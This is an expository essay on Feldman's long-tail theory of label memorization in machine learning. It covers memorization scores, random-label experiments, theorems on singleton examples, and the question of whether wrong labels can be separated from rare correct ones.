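# Long-tail memorization theory and the problem of separating wrong labels from rare correct ones

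## What it means for a model to memorize a label

A machine-learning model memorizes a label when it gives the recorded answer for a training example only because that example was in its training data. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) disputes the usual teaching that memorization is the opposite of generalization, the ability to answer correctly on new cases. His long-tail theory holds that when data contain many rare kinds of example, a model can be as accurate as possible only if it memorizes the labels of kinds that appear once, and that some of those labels will be wrong.

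Suppose each of 50,000 animal photographs has one label, such as bird, fish or dog. One photograph shows a kiwi, labelled "bird". Another shows a hedgehog, also labelled "bird" because somebody clicked the wrong button. The collection contains no other kiwis or hedgehogs. A program trained only on these pictures has the same kind of evidence in both cases: a small, brown, bristly animal on the ground, unlike every other picture labelled "bird", with a label that the rest of the collection neither confirms nor contradicts. If a model memorizes both labels, it will recognize kiwis but also label hedgehogs as birds. Memorizing neither may avoid the mistake about hedgehogs, but the model won't recognize kiwis. Can any training method reject wrong labels without also rejecting rare correct ones?

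A training set is a list of examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as a word. A learning algorithm takes the training set and returns a model, which assigns a label to any input, even one outside the set. The model fits an example if it outputs the label the training set gives. Its training error is the share of training examples it does not fit, and a model with zero training error interpolates its data. The model's generalization error is the share of new examples from the same source that it gets wrong, which researchers estimate on a test set held back from training. The generalization gap is generalization error minus training error, so a model that gets 2% of its training set and 30% of new examples wrong has a gap of 28 percentage points.

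### Networks that fit almost everything

Classical statistics gives a reason to expect that a good model will not fit every label. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the classical theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error only for families of models with limited capacity, which is roughly the ability to fit arbitrary labels. Anyone using a richer family should regularize, which means giving up some fit for simplicity. On this view, a well-tuned procedure should not fit the hedgehog labelled "bird", because doing so makes the model more complex without improving its accuracy on new pictures.

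Feldman observed that deep neural networks typically reach 95 to 100% training accuracy even when their test accuracy is much lower, often between 50 and 80%. Large datasets inevitably contain some wrong labels, and a network that fits nearly all of its training data must be fitting most of those too.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced every training label with a random one, so that no pattern connected pictures to labels and a network could output the given labels only by memorizing each one. They then trained a standard image network, Inception v3, on the random labels without retuning its settings. Accuracies below are percentages, and the gap is the difference between them.

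| Training labels | Regularization | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | data augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 | 14.34 |
| Original | none | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.73 |
| Random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18 | 0.09 | 91.09 |
| Random | none | 95.20 | 0.11 | 95.09 |

Random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1% accuracy, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing useful. They still fitted more than 90% of those labels. Two common regularizers, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training) and weight decay (which penalizes large parameters), lowered that share by only four percentage points. However, weight decay did prevent AlexNet, an older design, from converging on random labels.

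In a variant of the experiment closer to ordinary data, Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and varied the fraction. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing. A single network can thus learn the pattern in the intact labels and store the corrupted ones at the same time.

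These results ruled out the idea that networks generalize because they are unable to memorize. They left open why a network that can memorize anything does well on real data, which is still disputed. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the leading explanations, which credit training with a preference for "simple" solutions, lack any theorem linking this kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data. Feldman asked whether a perfect fit helps, rather than why it does so little harm, and to answer that he needed a measure of memorization for each example.

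### The memorization score

The measure compares two training runs, one with the example and one without it. Write $S$ for the training set, $(x_i, y_i)$ for its $i$-th example, $S^{\setminus i}$ for the set with that example removed, and $h$ for the model that the learning algorithm $A$ returns. Feldman's memorization score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

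The probabilities come from randomness in training, such as the random numbers from which a network starts. For the kiwi, one could train 100 models on the whole collection and 100 more without the kiwi. If 98 of the first group and 10 of the second output "bird" for the kiwi, the score is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88. In practice this method takes far too much computing, so researchers use estimates. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5.

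A sparrow among hundreds of sparrows has a much lower score. If 99 of 100 models label it "bird" when it is in the training set and 98 do when it is not, its score is 0.01. Models fit the kiwi and the sparrow almost equally well, but they memorize only the kiwi's label, because they could predict the sparrow's label from the other sparrows. A fitted label is memorized only when the rest of the data fail to predict it. If models give the recorded label with probability 0.10 without the example and 0.98 with it, the score is by definition 0.88.

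The model might predict the hedgehog's label with probability 0.97 when the example is in the training set and 0.09 when it is not, so the score is again 0.88. The score measures how much the model depends on an example to predict that example's label, whether or not the label is correct.

Averaged over the whole training set, the score turns into a familiar quantity. The average of the first probability is simply training accuracy. In the second probability the model has had no contact with example $i$, so the example serves as a new case from the same source, and the average is accuracy on new data. Subtracting one from the other gives, in expectation over the choice of training set,

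$$\text{average memorization score} = \text{error on new examples} - \text{training error},$$

which is the generalization gap. The one imprecision is that the error on new examples belongs to a model trained on $n-1$ examples instead of $n$, a difference that Feldman puts at typically less than $1/n$. (His printed lemma has the two error terms in the opposite order; the definition fixes the order given here.)

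Applying the identity to the ImageNet figures above gives an average memorization score of about 0.40 for the unregularized network trained on the original labels, and about 0.95 for the same network trained on random labels. These are rough estimates from single experiments, but they show that memorization on ordinary data was not marginal.

Label noise puts a lower bound on the average memorization score. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if even the best possible classifier would get a share $q$ of new labels wrong, then any model with zero training error has a generalization gap of at least $q$, however much data it trains on. By Feldman's identity, its average memorization score is also at least $q$, which is 0.05 if the best classifier would get 5% of new labels wrong.

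Some earlier work defined memorization as the gap between training and test accuracy, and so equated it with overfitting. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, reject that definition because an average cannot show which examples were memorized and because memorizing some examples improves accuracy on new data. The identity is compatible with their objection. A large gap implies a lot of memorization but not a bad model. A model with 80% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy has a gap of 10 points, while one with 100% and 75% has a gap of 25 points and makes fewer mistakes on new cases.

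### Four kinds of hard example

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) estimated memorization scores for standard image datasets. Images with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled. A high score therefore means that an example is hard to predict from the others, which can happen for at least four reasons.

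An atypical example is a correctly labeled example from a rare subpopulation, a group of similar examples that share a label. Such a group is rare but will turn up again often enough to matter. Feldman uses the example of birds, a class that includes many species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. If a species appears in only one training picture, half hidden by leaves, that picture is atypical. He considers subpopulations with a frequency on the order of one in $n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set. With 50,000 training pictures, such a group would supply about two of every 100,000 new pictures.

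Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, scored sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative, for memorization. In the highest-scoring negative review they print, the film "starts out with tremendous promise" but then falls into clichés. The review "A mess" scored 0. They approximated the scores with influence functions, which do not run from 0 to 1, so only the ranking is informative. Annotators had also marked the separate phrases of each sentence for sentiment, which provided a rough check on typicality. Among the tenth of negative reviews with the highest scores, 35.8% of phrases were positive on average, against 23.2% for all negative reviews.

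An outlier comes from a subpopulation so rare that learning it has almost no effect on accuracy. Feldman and Zhang mention images with no discernible features of their class. In a set of film reviews, one written as a cooking recipe would be an outlier even if its label were correct, because nothing like it is likely to appear again. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024) instead places outliers outside the distribution that generates the data and atypical examples inside it. On Feldman's account, both belong to the distribution and differ only in frequency, and seeing an example once gives very little evidence of how frequent its kind is.

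*Identifying Hard Noise in Long-Tailed Sample Distribution* (2022) gives a leopard labeled "cat" as an example of a wrong label. A text counterpart would be the review "A mess" labeled positive. The leopard stands out among a great many cats, but in a class with few pictures, the correctly labeled ones differ so much from one another that a mislabeled one is hardly more noticeable.

An ambiguous example is one whose input does not settle the label, such as a handwritten digit that some readers take for a 4 and others for a 9. Zheng and Jiang also used a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies another. In their most memorized pair with the label "implies", a man plays a keyboard in the first sentence and the piano in the second. Zheng and Jiang do not classify the pair, and someone who thinks a keyboard is plainly not a piano would call it mislabeled. Whether an example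 counts as ambiguous or mislabeled depends on how much disagreement one accepts before declaring a label wrong. Feldman's basic model excludes ambiguous inputs by assuming that subpopulations do not overlap and that each has a single label.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on memorization for often treating atypical and noisy examples as one category, although a designer would want to keep the atypical ones and suppress the noise. The criticism is fair, but the memorization score cannot separate the two. Usynin and colleagues distinguish useful from useless memorized examples by their effect on other data. The kiwi and the hedgehog both have high self-influence (another name for the memorization score), meaning that each has a large effect on the model's accuracy on itself. The kiwi also has high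 cross-influence, an effect on accuracy on different examples, because it helps the model with later pictures of kiwis. Measuring cross-influence requires other correctly labelled examples of the same kind, and the training set contains none for a label seen only once.

### Labels and verbatim text

Memorization has a second meaning, the one newspaper reports about chatbots mostly use, in which a model that generates text or images reproduces part of its training data almost exactly. Usynin and colleagues treat this as a privacy risk, and Li and colleagues list personal and proprietary information among the material that language models can regenerate. A classifier that has memorized the kiwi's label has retained far less. It answers "bird" when given the photograph, but may well be unable to reproduce the photograph.

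A language model can also recite a passage perfectly while the passage's memorization score stays near zero. The score compares training with and without one copy of the passage, and if the training data contains a thousand web pages with that passage, removing any one copy changes almost nothing. Usynin and colleagues report an argument that this insensitivity to duplicates is an advantage for measuring the memorization of rare data. They also note that the score extends to generative models if one replaces accuracy on a label with a performance measure that needs no label.

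Feldman limited his theory to labels because fitting them was what lacked an explanation. He also noted that neural networks memorize much more than labels, and cited later work showing that, for some data distributions, a learner must retain information about entire examples to get close to the best possible accuracy.

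## Why a label seen only once can be worth memorizing

Suppose every animal photograph in the collection is labeled correctly. Whether the kiwi's label is worth memorizing depends on how common kiwis are among new pictures. If one new picture in 50,000 shows a kiwi, a model that calls kiwis fish loses 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. If one in a billion does, it loses practically nothing. One photograph isn't enough to tell which is true. Feldman, who presented his theory in 2020 at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, instead calculates how common a kind of example is on average when it has appeared exactly once. That average is the expected loss of accuracy from getting that kind of example wrong.

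### The model and its main theorem

The basic model has $N$ subpopulations, each with one correct label. For now, all members of a subpopulation are identical, so a training set either includes "kiwi" or doesn't. The label prior, a probability distribution over labelings, describes what an algorithm can assume about labels in advance. Under a uniform prior, for example, knowing the labels of sparrows and ducks doesn't help predict the label of kiwis.

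Subpopulation frequencies come from a list $\pi$ of $N$ numbers that add up to 1. Each subpopulation is assigned a number drawn at random from the list, independently of the other subpopulations and of the labels, and the assigned numbers are then rescaled to add up to 1. This models a learner who knows, for example, that many kinds of animal are rare, but not which ones. The training set consists of $n$ examples drawn independently at these frequencies.

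The model compares an algorithm's generalization error, averaged over everything this process could produce, with the lowest error any algorithm could reach from the same training set. Some subpopulations never appear in training, and even the best algorithm can only guess on those. Comparing with a perfect classifier would mix these unavoidable mistakes with the avoidable ones.

Let $u_\ell$ be the expected number of subpopulations that occur exactly $\ell$ times in the training set and that the trained model labels wrongly. Theorem 2.3 then gives, for every algorithm and every training set,

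$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{optimal error}+\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\tau_\ell\,u_\ell ,$$

where $\tau_\ell$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has occurred $\ell$ times. For singletons it is

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]},$$

with $\alpha$ the randomly assigned frequency of one subpopulation. This is Bayes's rule. For a subpopulation of frequency $\alpha$, the chance that one particular draw lands on it and the other $n-1$ miss it is $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The denominator averages that chance over all possible frequencies. The numerator does the same but multiplies by $\alpha$ first, so the ratio is the average frequency among subpopulations seen once.

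The proof holds the training set fixed and adds up the error one subpopulation at a time. Each contributes the probability that the model mislabels it, multiplied by its share of new examples. Because the model assigns frequencies independently of labels, learning that kiwis are birds changes nothing about how common kiwis are, and one can average the two factors separately. For a subpopulation with $\ell$ training examples the average share is $\tau_\ell$. The total is therefore

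$$\text{error}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\tau_\ell\,u_\ell+\text{error on subpopulations that never appeared}.$$

An algorithm that fits every training label makes the sum zero. It can still choose the most likely label for each unseen subpopulation, which minimizes the last term, and that minimum is the optimal error. Each singleton that a model mislabels adds $\tau_1$ to its error beyond this optimum.

So the best algorithm in this setting fits every training label, including outliers, and it does not need to know $\pi$ to do so. This result relies on the simplifying assumption that fitting one label never changes the prediction for another subpopulation. A real network that memorizes the kiwi might start classifying hedgehogs as birds. The bound still holds, since a network that leaves singletons unfitted still falls short of the optimum, but it does not guarantee that a network that fits them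 will come close to the optimum.

### Two worked cases

The simplest illustration uses two frequencies. Half of all examples come from $n/2$ subpopulations with frequency $1/n$ each, and the other half from $n^2/2$ subpopulations with frequency $1/n^2$ each. With 50,000 training pictures, there are 25,000 kinds of animal that each account for one picture in 50,000, and 1.25 billion kinds that each account for one in 2.5 billion. Only the 25,000 more common kinds are frequent enough to matter individually.

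A subpopulation with frequency $1/n$ occurs exactly once with probability about $1/e$, or 0.37. The training set therefore contains about $0.18n$ atypical singletons, or 9,200 pictures. Almost every picture from the very rare group is also a singleton, because its subpopulation almost never appears twice. These outliers add another $0.5n$ singletons, or 25,000 pictures. A randomly chosen singleton is atypical with probability $0.18/0.68$, or about 0.27. The outliers add almost nothing to the average frequency of a singleton's subpopulation, $\tau_1$, which is therefore about $0.27/n$.

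An algorithm that mislabels $0.5n$ singletons, half of its training set, has an excess error of $0.5 \times 0.27$, about 13 percentage points. If there are two equally likely labels and the algorithm guesses on all the singletons, it gets half of them right and its excess error is about 9 percentage points. This excess is added to the best possible error, which is about 34% because about 68% of new pictures show kinds that never appeared in training, and a guess between two labels is wrong half the time.

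A more realistic list follows Zipf's law, which word frequencies roughly obey: the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Feldman sets both $N$ and $n$ to 50,000. The rarest subpopulation then has a frequency of about $0.09/n$, and about 17% of the training examples are singletons. Each singleton that an algorithm gets wrong adds at least $0.47/n$ to its expected error, about five times what it would add if every singleton came from the rarest subpopulation. With ten equally likely classes, an algorithm that guesses on singletons is wrong nine times in ten, so its error rises by $0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47$, or about 7 percentage points, from an optimal error of about 15% to about 22%.

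### Frequencies near one in *n*

A large number of singletons does not by itself make memorization worthwhile. What counts is whether subpopulations with frequencies around $1/n$ supply a substantial share of the data. Call that share the weight of a range of frequencies. Lemma 2.6 gives the lower bound

$$\tau_1\ \ge\ \frac{1}{5n}\cdot\text{weight}\left[\frac{1}{3n},\frac{2}{n}\right]$$

for large $n$ and $N$. The constants are crude. In the Zipf case this range has a weight of about 0.16, so the lemma guarantees only $0.03/n$ where the exact formula gives $0.47/n$. Its use is qualitative: if the weight near $1/n$ is substantial, each unfitted singleton costs something on the order of $1/n$.

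Lemma 2.7 covers data with a gap in that region. Suppose that half of the 50,000 pictures come from animals common enough to appear more than 25 times on average, and the other half from kinds rarer than one in 5 billion. The training set again has about 25,000 singletons, but practically all of them are outliers. By the lemma, an algorithm that fits none of them loses at most $1/n$ in accuracy, or 0.002 percentage points. In the two-frequency case, where about 9,200 atypical singletons are mixed in with the outliers, guessing on all the singletons lowers accuracy by 9 points.

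The evidence that real data have a long tail comes mostly from datasets with unusually detailed annotation. In SUN, a benchmark for detecting objects in scenes, a few object classes have very many examples and most have few. Within single classes such as "bus" and "person", the patterns of visible parts also have a long tail. Collections with more than 10,000 fine-grained labels, such as individual bird species, have the same kind of distribution.

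Most benchmarks have no such annotation. A dataset can also have equal numbers of pictures per class and still have a long tail inside each class, which is why Li and colleagues treat class imbalance and atypicality within a class as separate levels. The premise is even harder to check because, as Feldman remarks, subpopulations depend on the representation the algorithm uses and so need not match any category a person would name. If a dataset looks evenly spread by species and viewpoint, a defender of the theory can always say that the tail lies in some other grouping. The premise then has to be judged by its predictions about what happens when someone removes a memorized example, which Feldman and Zhang set out to test.

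A different objection is that long-tailed data should be defined by atypicality instead of frequency. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) defines a tail example by a noise pattern that does not align with the feature its class shares, and illustrates this with a set of oddly written 3s. That may describe well the examples that are hard to learn, but a pattern that belongs to one example alone cannot help with any other, so such an example is an outlier in the terms used here. An odd way of writing a 3 is worth memorizing only if other people write it that way too, at least about once in every $n$ digits.

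### Larger datasets

More data lowers the critical frequency, since $1/n$ shrinks as $n$ grows. The table uses Zipf frequencies and ten equally likely classes. All the optimal errors and the rest of the first row are Feldman's, and the other entries are calculated from the same formulas.

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Optimal error | Cost per unfitted singleton | Extra error from guessing on all singletons |
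|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 15% | 0.47/*n* | 7 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 0.65/*n* | 7.0 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 0.70/*n* | 7.9 points |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.8/*n* | 3.3 points |

With 5,000 subpopulations, five times as much data cuts the optimal error from 11.3% to 1.8%. Guessing on singletons still adds 3.3 points, which nearly triples the error. Few singletons remain, but even the rarest subpopulation now has slightly more than one expected example, so none of the singletons is an outlier and fitting each one reduces the error by more relative to $1/n$. At 500,000 examples, singletons practically disappear, and so does the added error.

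That happy ending requires the number of subpopulations to stay put. Larger collections of photographs usually contain new kinds of thing as well as more of the old ones. If $N$ grows in step with $n$, the cost of guessing falls from about 7 points at 50,000 to about 5 points at 5 million. (The theory describes this cost as bounded below by a constant. Strictly, for a Zipf list it shrinks like $1/\ln N$, which is too slow to offer much relief.)

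An experiment on two real datasets is at least compatible with this. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave every training picture a random label as well as its real one and added an output layer that tried to predict the random label. The layer can succeed only if the network's representation retains details of individual pictures. They then penalized the rest of the network whenever the layer succeeded. On ImageNet the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has only 50,000 small pictures in 100 classes, even a weak penalty lowered test accuracy. They hypothesize that memorization helps when the training data are too sparse a sample of the world. However, the two runs also used different network designs, and the extra layer measures how much a network retains about each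 picture, not the memorization score of its real label.

How much a model retains about each example may depend on how much data it has. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) describes the tail as many small subproblems, each with little data. To reach useful accuracy on such a subproblem, a model must exploit weak correlations between the available examples and unseen ones, which requires memorizing almost all the features of the available examples. With more data, an algorithm can average out some of the randomness and keep only the features that correlate most strongly. More data may thus reduce the number of singletons and the detail that a model needs to store about rare examples.

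### Labels that the rest of the data predict

Theorem 2.3 is about fitting labels, and an algorithm has to memorize a label to fit it only when the rest of the data do not predict it. Suppose that in the 50,000-picture Zipf case, the other pictures made the label of every singleton 95% certain. An algorithm that memorized none of the singleton labels would then get 5% of them wrong instead of 90%, and its excess error would fall from about 7 points to 0.4.

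Pretraining is the most plausible way for a model to predict a rare label without memorizing it. A network pretrained on hundreds of millions of pictures has probably had kiwis among them, and it may place a new kiwi close to other birds before anyone supplies a label. Pretraining therefore seems to make memorization unnecessary for many of the singletons in an ordinary benchmark, which weakens the theory's numerical estimates considerably. But pretraining data have a long tail too, and pretraining helps little with a kind of example that is rare in both collections. Some labels also follow a local convention. A model can hardly infer from text about other banks whether a particular bank files a certain kind of complaint under "fraud" or "fees". The theory also doesn't require a label to be unpredictable in principle, only that the algorithm cannot find the rule with the computation available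 to it.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found that wrong labels barely affected the training of pretrained language models, which reached near-optimal results even on extremely noisy data. But the models learned mainly from frequent patterns, and they largely failed to recognize rare entities, such as uncommon names, or to learn from a handful of examples. Pretraining had made these models robust to wrong labels without making rare cases predictable. Today's models are far larger and much better at learning from a few examples, so they may not fail in the same way.

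*Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) appears to show mathematically that rare examples need memorizing. In its model, the positive examples form one cluster, most negative examples form a second cluster on one side of it, and a small share of the negatives, $1-p$, forms a third on the other side. A linear classifier, which can draw only one straight boundary, puts the rare cluster with the positives, so its error stays at about $(1-p)/2$ however far apart the clusters are. That is 5% if a tenth of the negatives are rare. A classifier that allows for two negative clusters gets its error close to zero.

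Bolatov and colleagues attribute the difference to memorization, but their successful classifier is given the layout of the clusters, their spread and the value of $p$ in advance. It estimates only the position of the center, which determines all three cluster positions, and the two common clusters are enough for that. It could label the rare cluster correctly without a single rare training example, and removing one such example would hardly change its predictions, so the memorization score would be close to zero. They prove instead that a model needs enough capacity to represent a rare subpopulation. Their own discussion is close to this reading, since it describes the linear classifier as underfitting and the other as fitting properly.

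They also trained classifiers on 6,920 film reviews, starting from a pretrained language model. Training the whole network led to fewer mistakes than keeping the pretrained features fixed and training only a linear layer on top. The gap narrowed slightly when they removed the most memorized reviews from the training set. This fits the theory, but training the whole network can also improve its features for ordinary reviews, so the comparison does not isolate the value of memorizing rare ones.

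### Frequencies that the algorithm does not know

In the two-frequency case, an algorithm that knows the true frequencies could leave all 25,000 outliers unfitted and lose at most $1/n$. An algorithm that mislabels the same number of singletons, but has to choose them without knowing the frequencies, loses 13 points. Memorizing outliers is therefore necessary only because the algorithm doesn't know how common each kind is.

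In practice, there is usually some evidence of how common an example's kind is. A large pool of unlabeled photographs would show how often kiwis appear. Appearance can also help, because a blurred picture with no discernible animal is less likely to be worth memorizing than a sharp picture of an unfamiliar bird. The model excludes both kinds of evidence by assigning frequencies at random. It also excludes evidence from the labels. If rare kinds were concentrated in one class, a label would provide evidence about frequency, and one could no longer average the two factors in the proof separately.

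The kiwi's label is still worth memorizing. With better information, the expected error from leaving a singleton unfitted becomes its expected frequency given that information, so it rises for some examples and falls for others. An algorithm could then safely ignore the singletons that add little error, but as long as labels are correct, doing so would not improve its accuracy, and it would still have to memorize the others. Frequency also doesn't reveal whether a label is right. If the unlabeled pool contained many hedgehogs, the label on the hedgehog marked "bird" would have a larger effect on accuracy, but there would still be no sign that it was wrong.

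The usual theoretical guarantees are also a poor guide here because they ignore frequencies. A common way to choose how closely to fit the training data is to minimize an upper bound on generalization error, based for instance on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. A bound that ignores the list of frequencies must hold even if every singleton is an outlier. An algorithm that minimizes such a bound will therefore fit no singletons, which substantially increases its error in the two-frequency case.

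### From one photograph to a whole subpopulation

The argument so far has treated all kiwis as the same data point. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so the theorem as stated does not show that fitting them helps. If we changed a trained classifier's answers on only the exact training pictures, so that it got them all wrong, its generalization error would stay the same because no new picture is identical to an old one. Changing those answers to fit every training picture would not improve it either. Fitting a photograph of a kiwi matters only if the classifier's prediction on it is linked to its predictions on other kiwi photographs.

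Feldman calls this link subpopulation coupling and measures its strength by a number $\lambda_\ell$ between 0 and 1 for subpopulations with $\ell$ training examples. For a singleton, the distribution of the model's predictions on the training example may differ from the distribution of its predictions on a random member of the same subpopulation by at most $1-\lambda_1$ in total variation distance. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of labels. At $\lambda_1=1$ the two distributions are identical. Theorem 3.2 repeats the earlier bound with $\lambda_\ell\tau_\ell$ in place of $\tau_\ell$, so a coupling of one half halves the guaranteed excess error from an unfitted singleton.

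For a training method without randomness, the bound holds because a model that mislabels the training kiwi also mislabels at least a share $\lambda_1$ of all kiwis. With random training, the definition supports a slightly weaker bound: a singleton that the model mislabels with probability $q$ adds at least $\tau_1(q-1+\lambda_1)$ to the expected error. The two bounds are equal when $q$ or $\lambda_1$ equals 1. The theorem also assumes that subpopulations do not overlap. A small probability of overlap adds only a small correction, but heavy overlap makes the analysis much more complicated.

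Some algorithms have this property almost by construction. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, so if kiwis resemble each other more than they resemble anything else, one labeled kiwi determines the label of all the others. Linear classifiers with a large margin also have the property when subpopulations point in nearly independent directions, but the proof needs far more dimensions than the $n$ training examples. Its conditions cannot be met with $n$ dimensions or fewer. In its concrete example, on the order of $n^2$ dimensions are enough, which means billions for 50,000 pictures. The last hidden layer of an image network usually has a few thousand. For deep networks, coupling is therefore a conjecture based on their resemblance to these simpler methods.

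A network might memorize the label of its only kiwi photograph by relying on a scratch in the corner, and learn nothing about kiwis. Memorization would then be harmless but useless. No theorem rules this out, and it surely happens for some examples, so experiments are needed to show that memorization can help. Feldman and Zhang found many pairs in which removing one memorized training picture lowered accuracy on a visually similar test picture.

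A single example can also help a model on inputs outside the example's own subpopulation. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a linear model in which each input contains a few of a very large number of features, and each feature adds a fixed amount to the correct answer. Some features are common and many are rare. Most training examples contain at most one rare feature, so once a model has learned the common ones, it can attribute the rest of the answer to the rare one. Zhou, Ma and Ge prove that a model that memorizes the training set can learn the effects of many features that occurred only once. It can then predict the answer for inputs that combine several of these features, even if no training example did.

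Researchers tested this idea on networks trained to add three handwritten digits. In one version, they inserted characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, with exactly one training image for each character. Networks that processed the three images separately before adding gave correct answers on new inputs with two such characters, if they had memorized the training data. Results were much worse with strong weight decay, which prevented memorization, and also with a design that processed all three images as a single input. The networks therefore needed both memorization and a suitable architecture to reuse what they learned from a single example.

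The same mechanism also reproduces errors. If the recorded answers contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the value learned for a feature that occurred once includes the noise of its only example, and the bound for an input that combines $t$ such features grows to $\sigma^2 t$.

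## When the theory says a wrong label should be fitted

The argument for memorizing the kiwi's label assumed that annotators had labeled every photograph correctly. Without that assumption, a learner with one picture of some kind of animal can't determine how common that kind is among new pictures or whether the label is right.

### Frequency and correctness

Neither fact settles the other, so a singleton can be in any of four situations.

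| | The label is right | The label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The kind makes up about one new picture in *n*** | Fitting the label improves accuracy on later pictures of that kind | Fitting the label causes mistakes on later pictures of that kind |
| **The kind is far rarer** | Fitting the label has almost no effect | Fitting the label has almost no effect |

Writers on memorization often conflate the two facts. Usynin and colleagues put useless, low-quality and mislabeled examples into one category and, citing Feldman, call it statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations at training time. But Feldman's impossibility argument concerns only frequency. A learner cannot tell from one photograph whether its subpopulation is atypical or an outlier. On wrong labels, he argues that a learner should fit a singleton's label as long as that label is more likely than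 any other to be correct. That depends on the annotators, and a learner may know a good deal about them.

Even Li and colleagues, who want to keep noise and atypicality apart, treat noise as the finest of three levels of one long tail. That suggests that a wrong label is an extreme form of rarity, but an annotator can just as easily click the wrong button on a photo of a common bird such as a sparrow. Finding out whether a label is wrong also takes different evidence from finding out how rare the example is. A second annotator could settle whether a photo shows a hedgehog without revealing how often hedgehogs will turn up.

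### The label margin

To allow for wrong labels, Feldman gives each subpopulation a true label and lets a second, possibly random, process produce the label that appears in the training set. The learner sees the recorded labels, but its error counts against the true ones. For a singleton $x_i$ with recorded label $y_i$, the label margin is

$$\mathrm{conf}(i)=\max\Big\{0,\ \Pr[f(x_i)=y_i\mid Z]-\max_{y\neq y_i}\Pr[f(x_i)=y\mid Z]\Big\},$$

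where $f$ is the true labeling and $Z$ is the whole training set, including $y_i$ itself. If the hedgehog is a bird with probability 0.7, given everything in the data, and the likeliest alternative has probability 0.2, the margin is 0.5. If some other label is at least as likely as "bird", the margin is zero. (Feldman's text prints "min" where the first "max" stands here. With "min" the margin could never be positive and the theorem would be empty, and the proof needs "max".)

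Theorem 2.4 then gives, for every algorithm and every training set,

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{optimal error}+\tau_1\sum_{i\ \text{singleton}}\mathrm{conf}(i)\cdot\Pr[h(x_i)\neq y_i].$$

$\tau_1$ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appears once in the training data, so not fitting a singleton's label raises the expected error by at least $\tau_1$ times the label margin.

The proof follows the earlier one, except that it multiplies each subpopulation's expected frequency by the probability that the model's answer is wrong minus the probability that the best possible answer is wrong. This difference is never negative, so keeping only the singletons gives a lower bound. If the model rejects a singleton's recorded label, the best answer is right with at least the probability of the recorded label, while the model's answer is right with at most the probability of the likeliest alternative.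 The difference is therefore at least the margin, and the expected frequency is $\tau_1$.

In this formula, frequency determines how much is at stake, and the margin determines the best answer. If "bird" is the likeliest label for the hedgehog, a learner should answer "bird" whether hedgehogs are fairly common or almost never appear. Uncertainty about frequency affects the choice only when fitting a label has some drawback of its own, such as using up limited capacity or harming predictions on other kinds.

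When labels are noisy, repeating the recorded ones is no longer always best, so an optimal algorithm needs enough information about the annotators' errors to determine which label is most likely. The "optimal error" in Theorem 2.4 is the error of an algorithm that is given the annotators' full error pattern.

### Random errors among ten classes

In Feldman's simple example of label noise, the correct label is kept with probability $\kappa$ and otherwise replaced by a uniformly random draw from all the classes. Suppose that there are ten classes, that 10% of the labels are replaced, and that the other pictures give no hint about a singleton's class. One replacement in ten is correct by chance, so a recorded label is correct with probability 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91, and each of the nine alternatives has probability 0.01. The margin is 0.91 − 0.01 = 0.90, which equals $\kappa$.

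Among 1,000 such singletons, fitting every label gives about 910 right answers, while guessing gives about 100. In the Zipf example with 50,000 pictures, the subpopulations seen once supply about 8% of new pictures. Fitting their labels gets 9% of those pictures wrong, which adds 0.7 percentage points of error, while guessing adds roughly 7.

Suppose the learner also had a perfect detector of wrong labels. For each of the 90 wrong ones, it could rule out the recorded label and guess among the other nine. This would give about 10 more right answers in total and raise accuracy in the Zipf example by less than 0.1 points. A learner also given the correct labels would gain the full 0.7. Under these assumptions, finding the wrong labels among singletons improves accuracy little unless somebody also corrects them.

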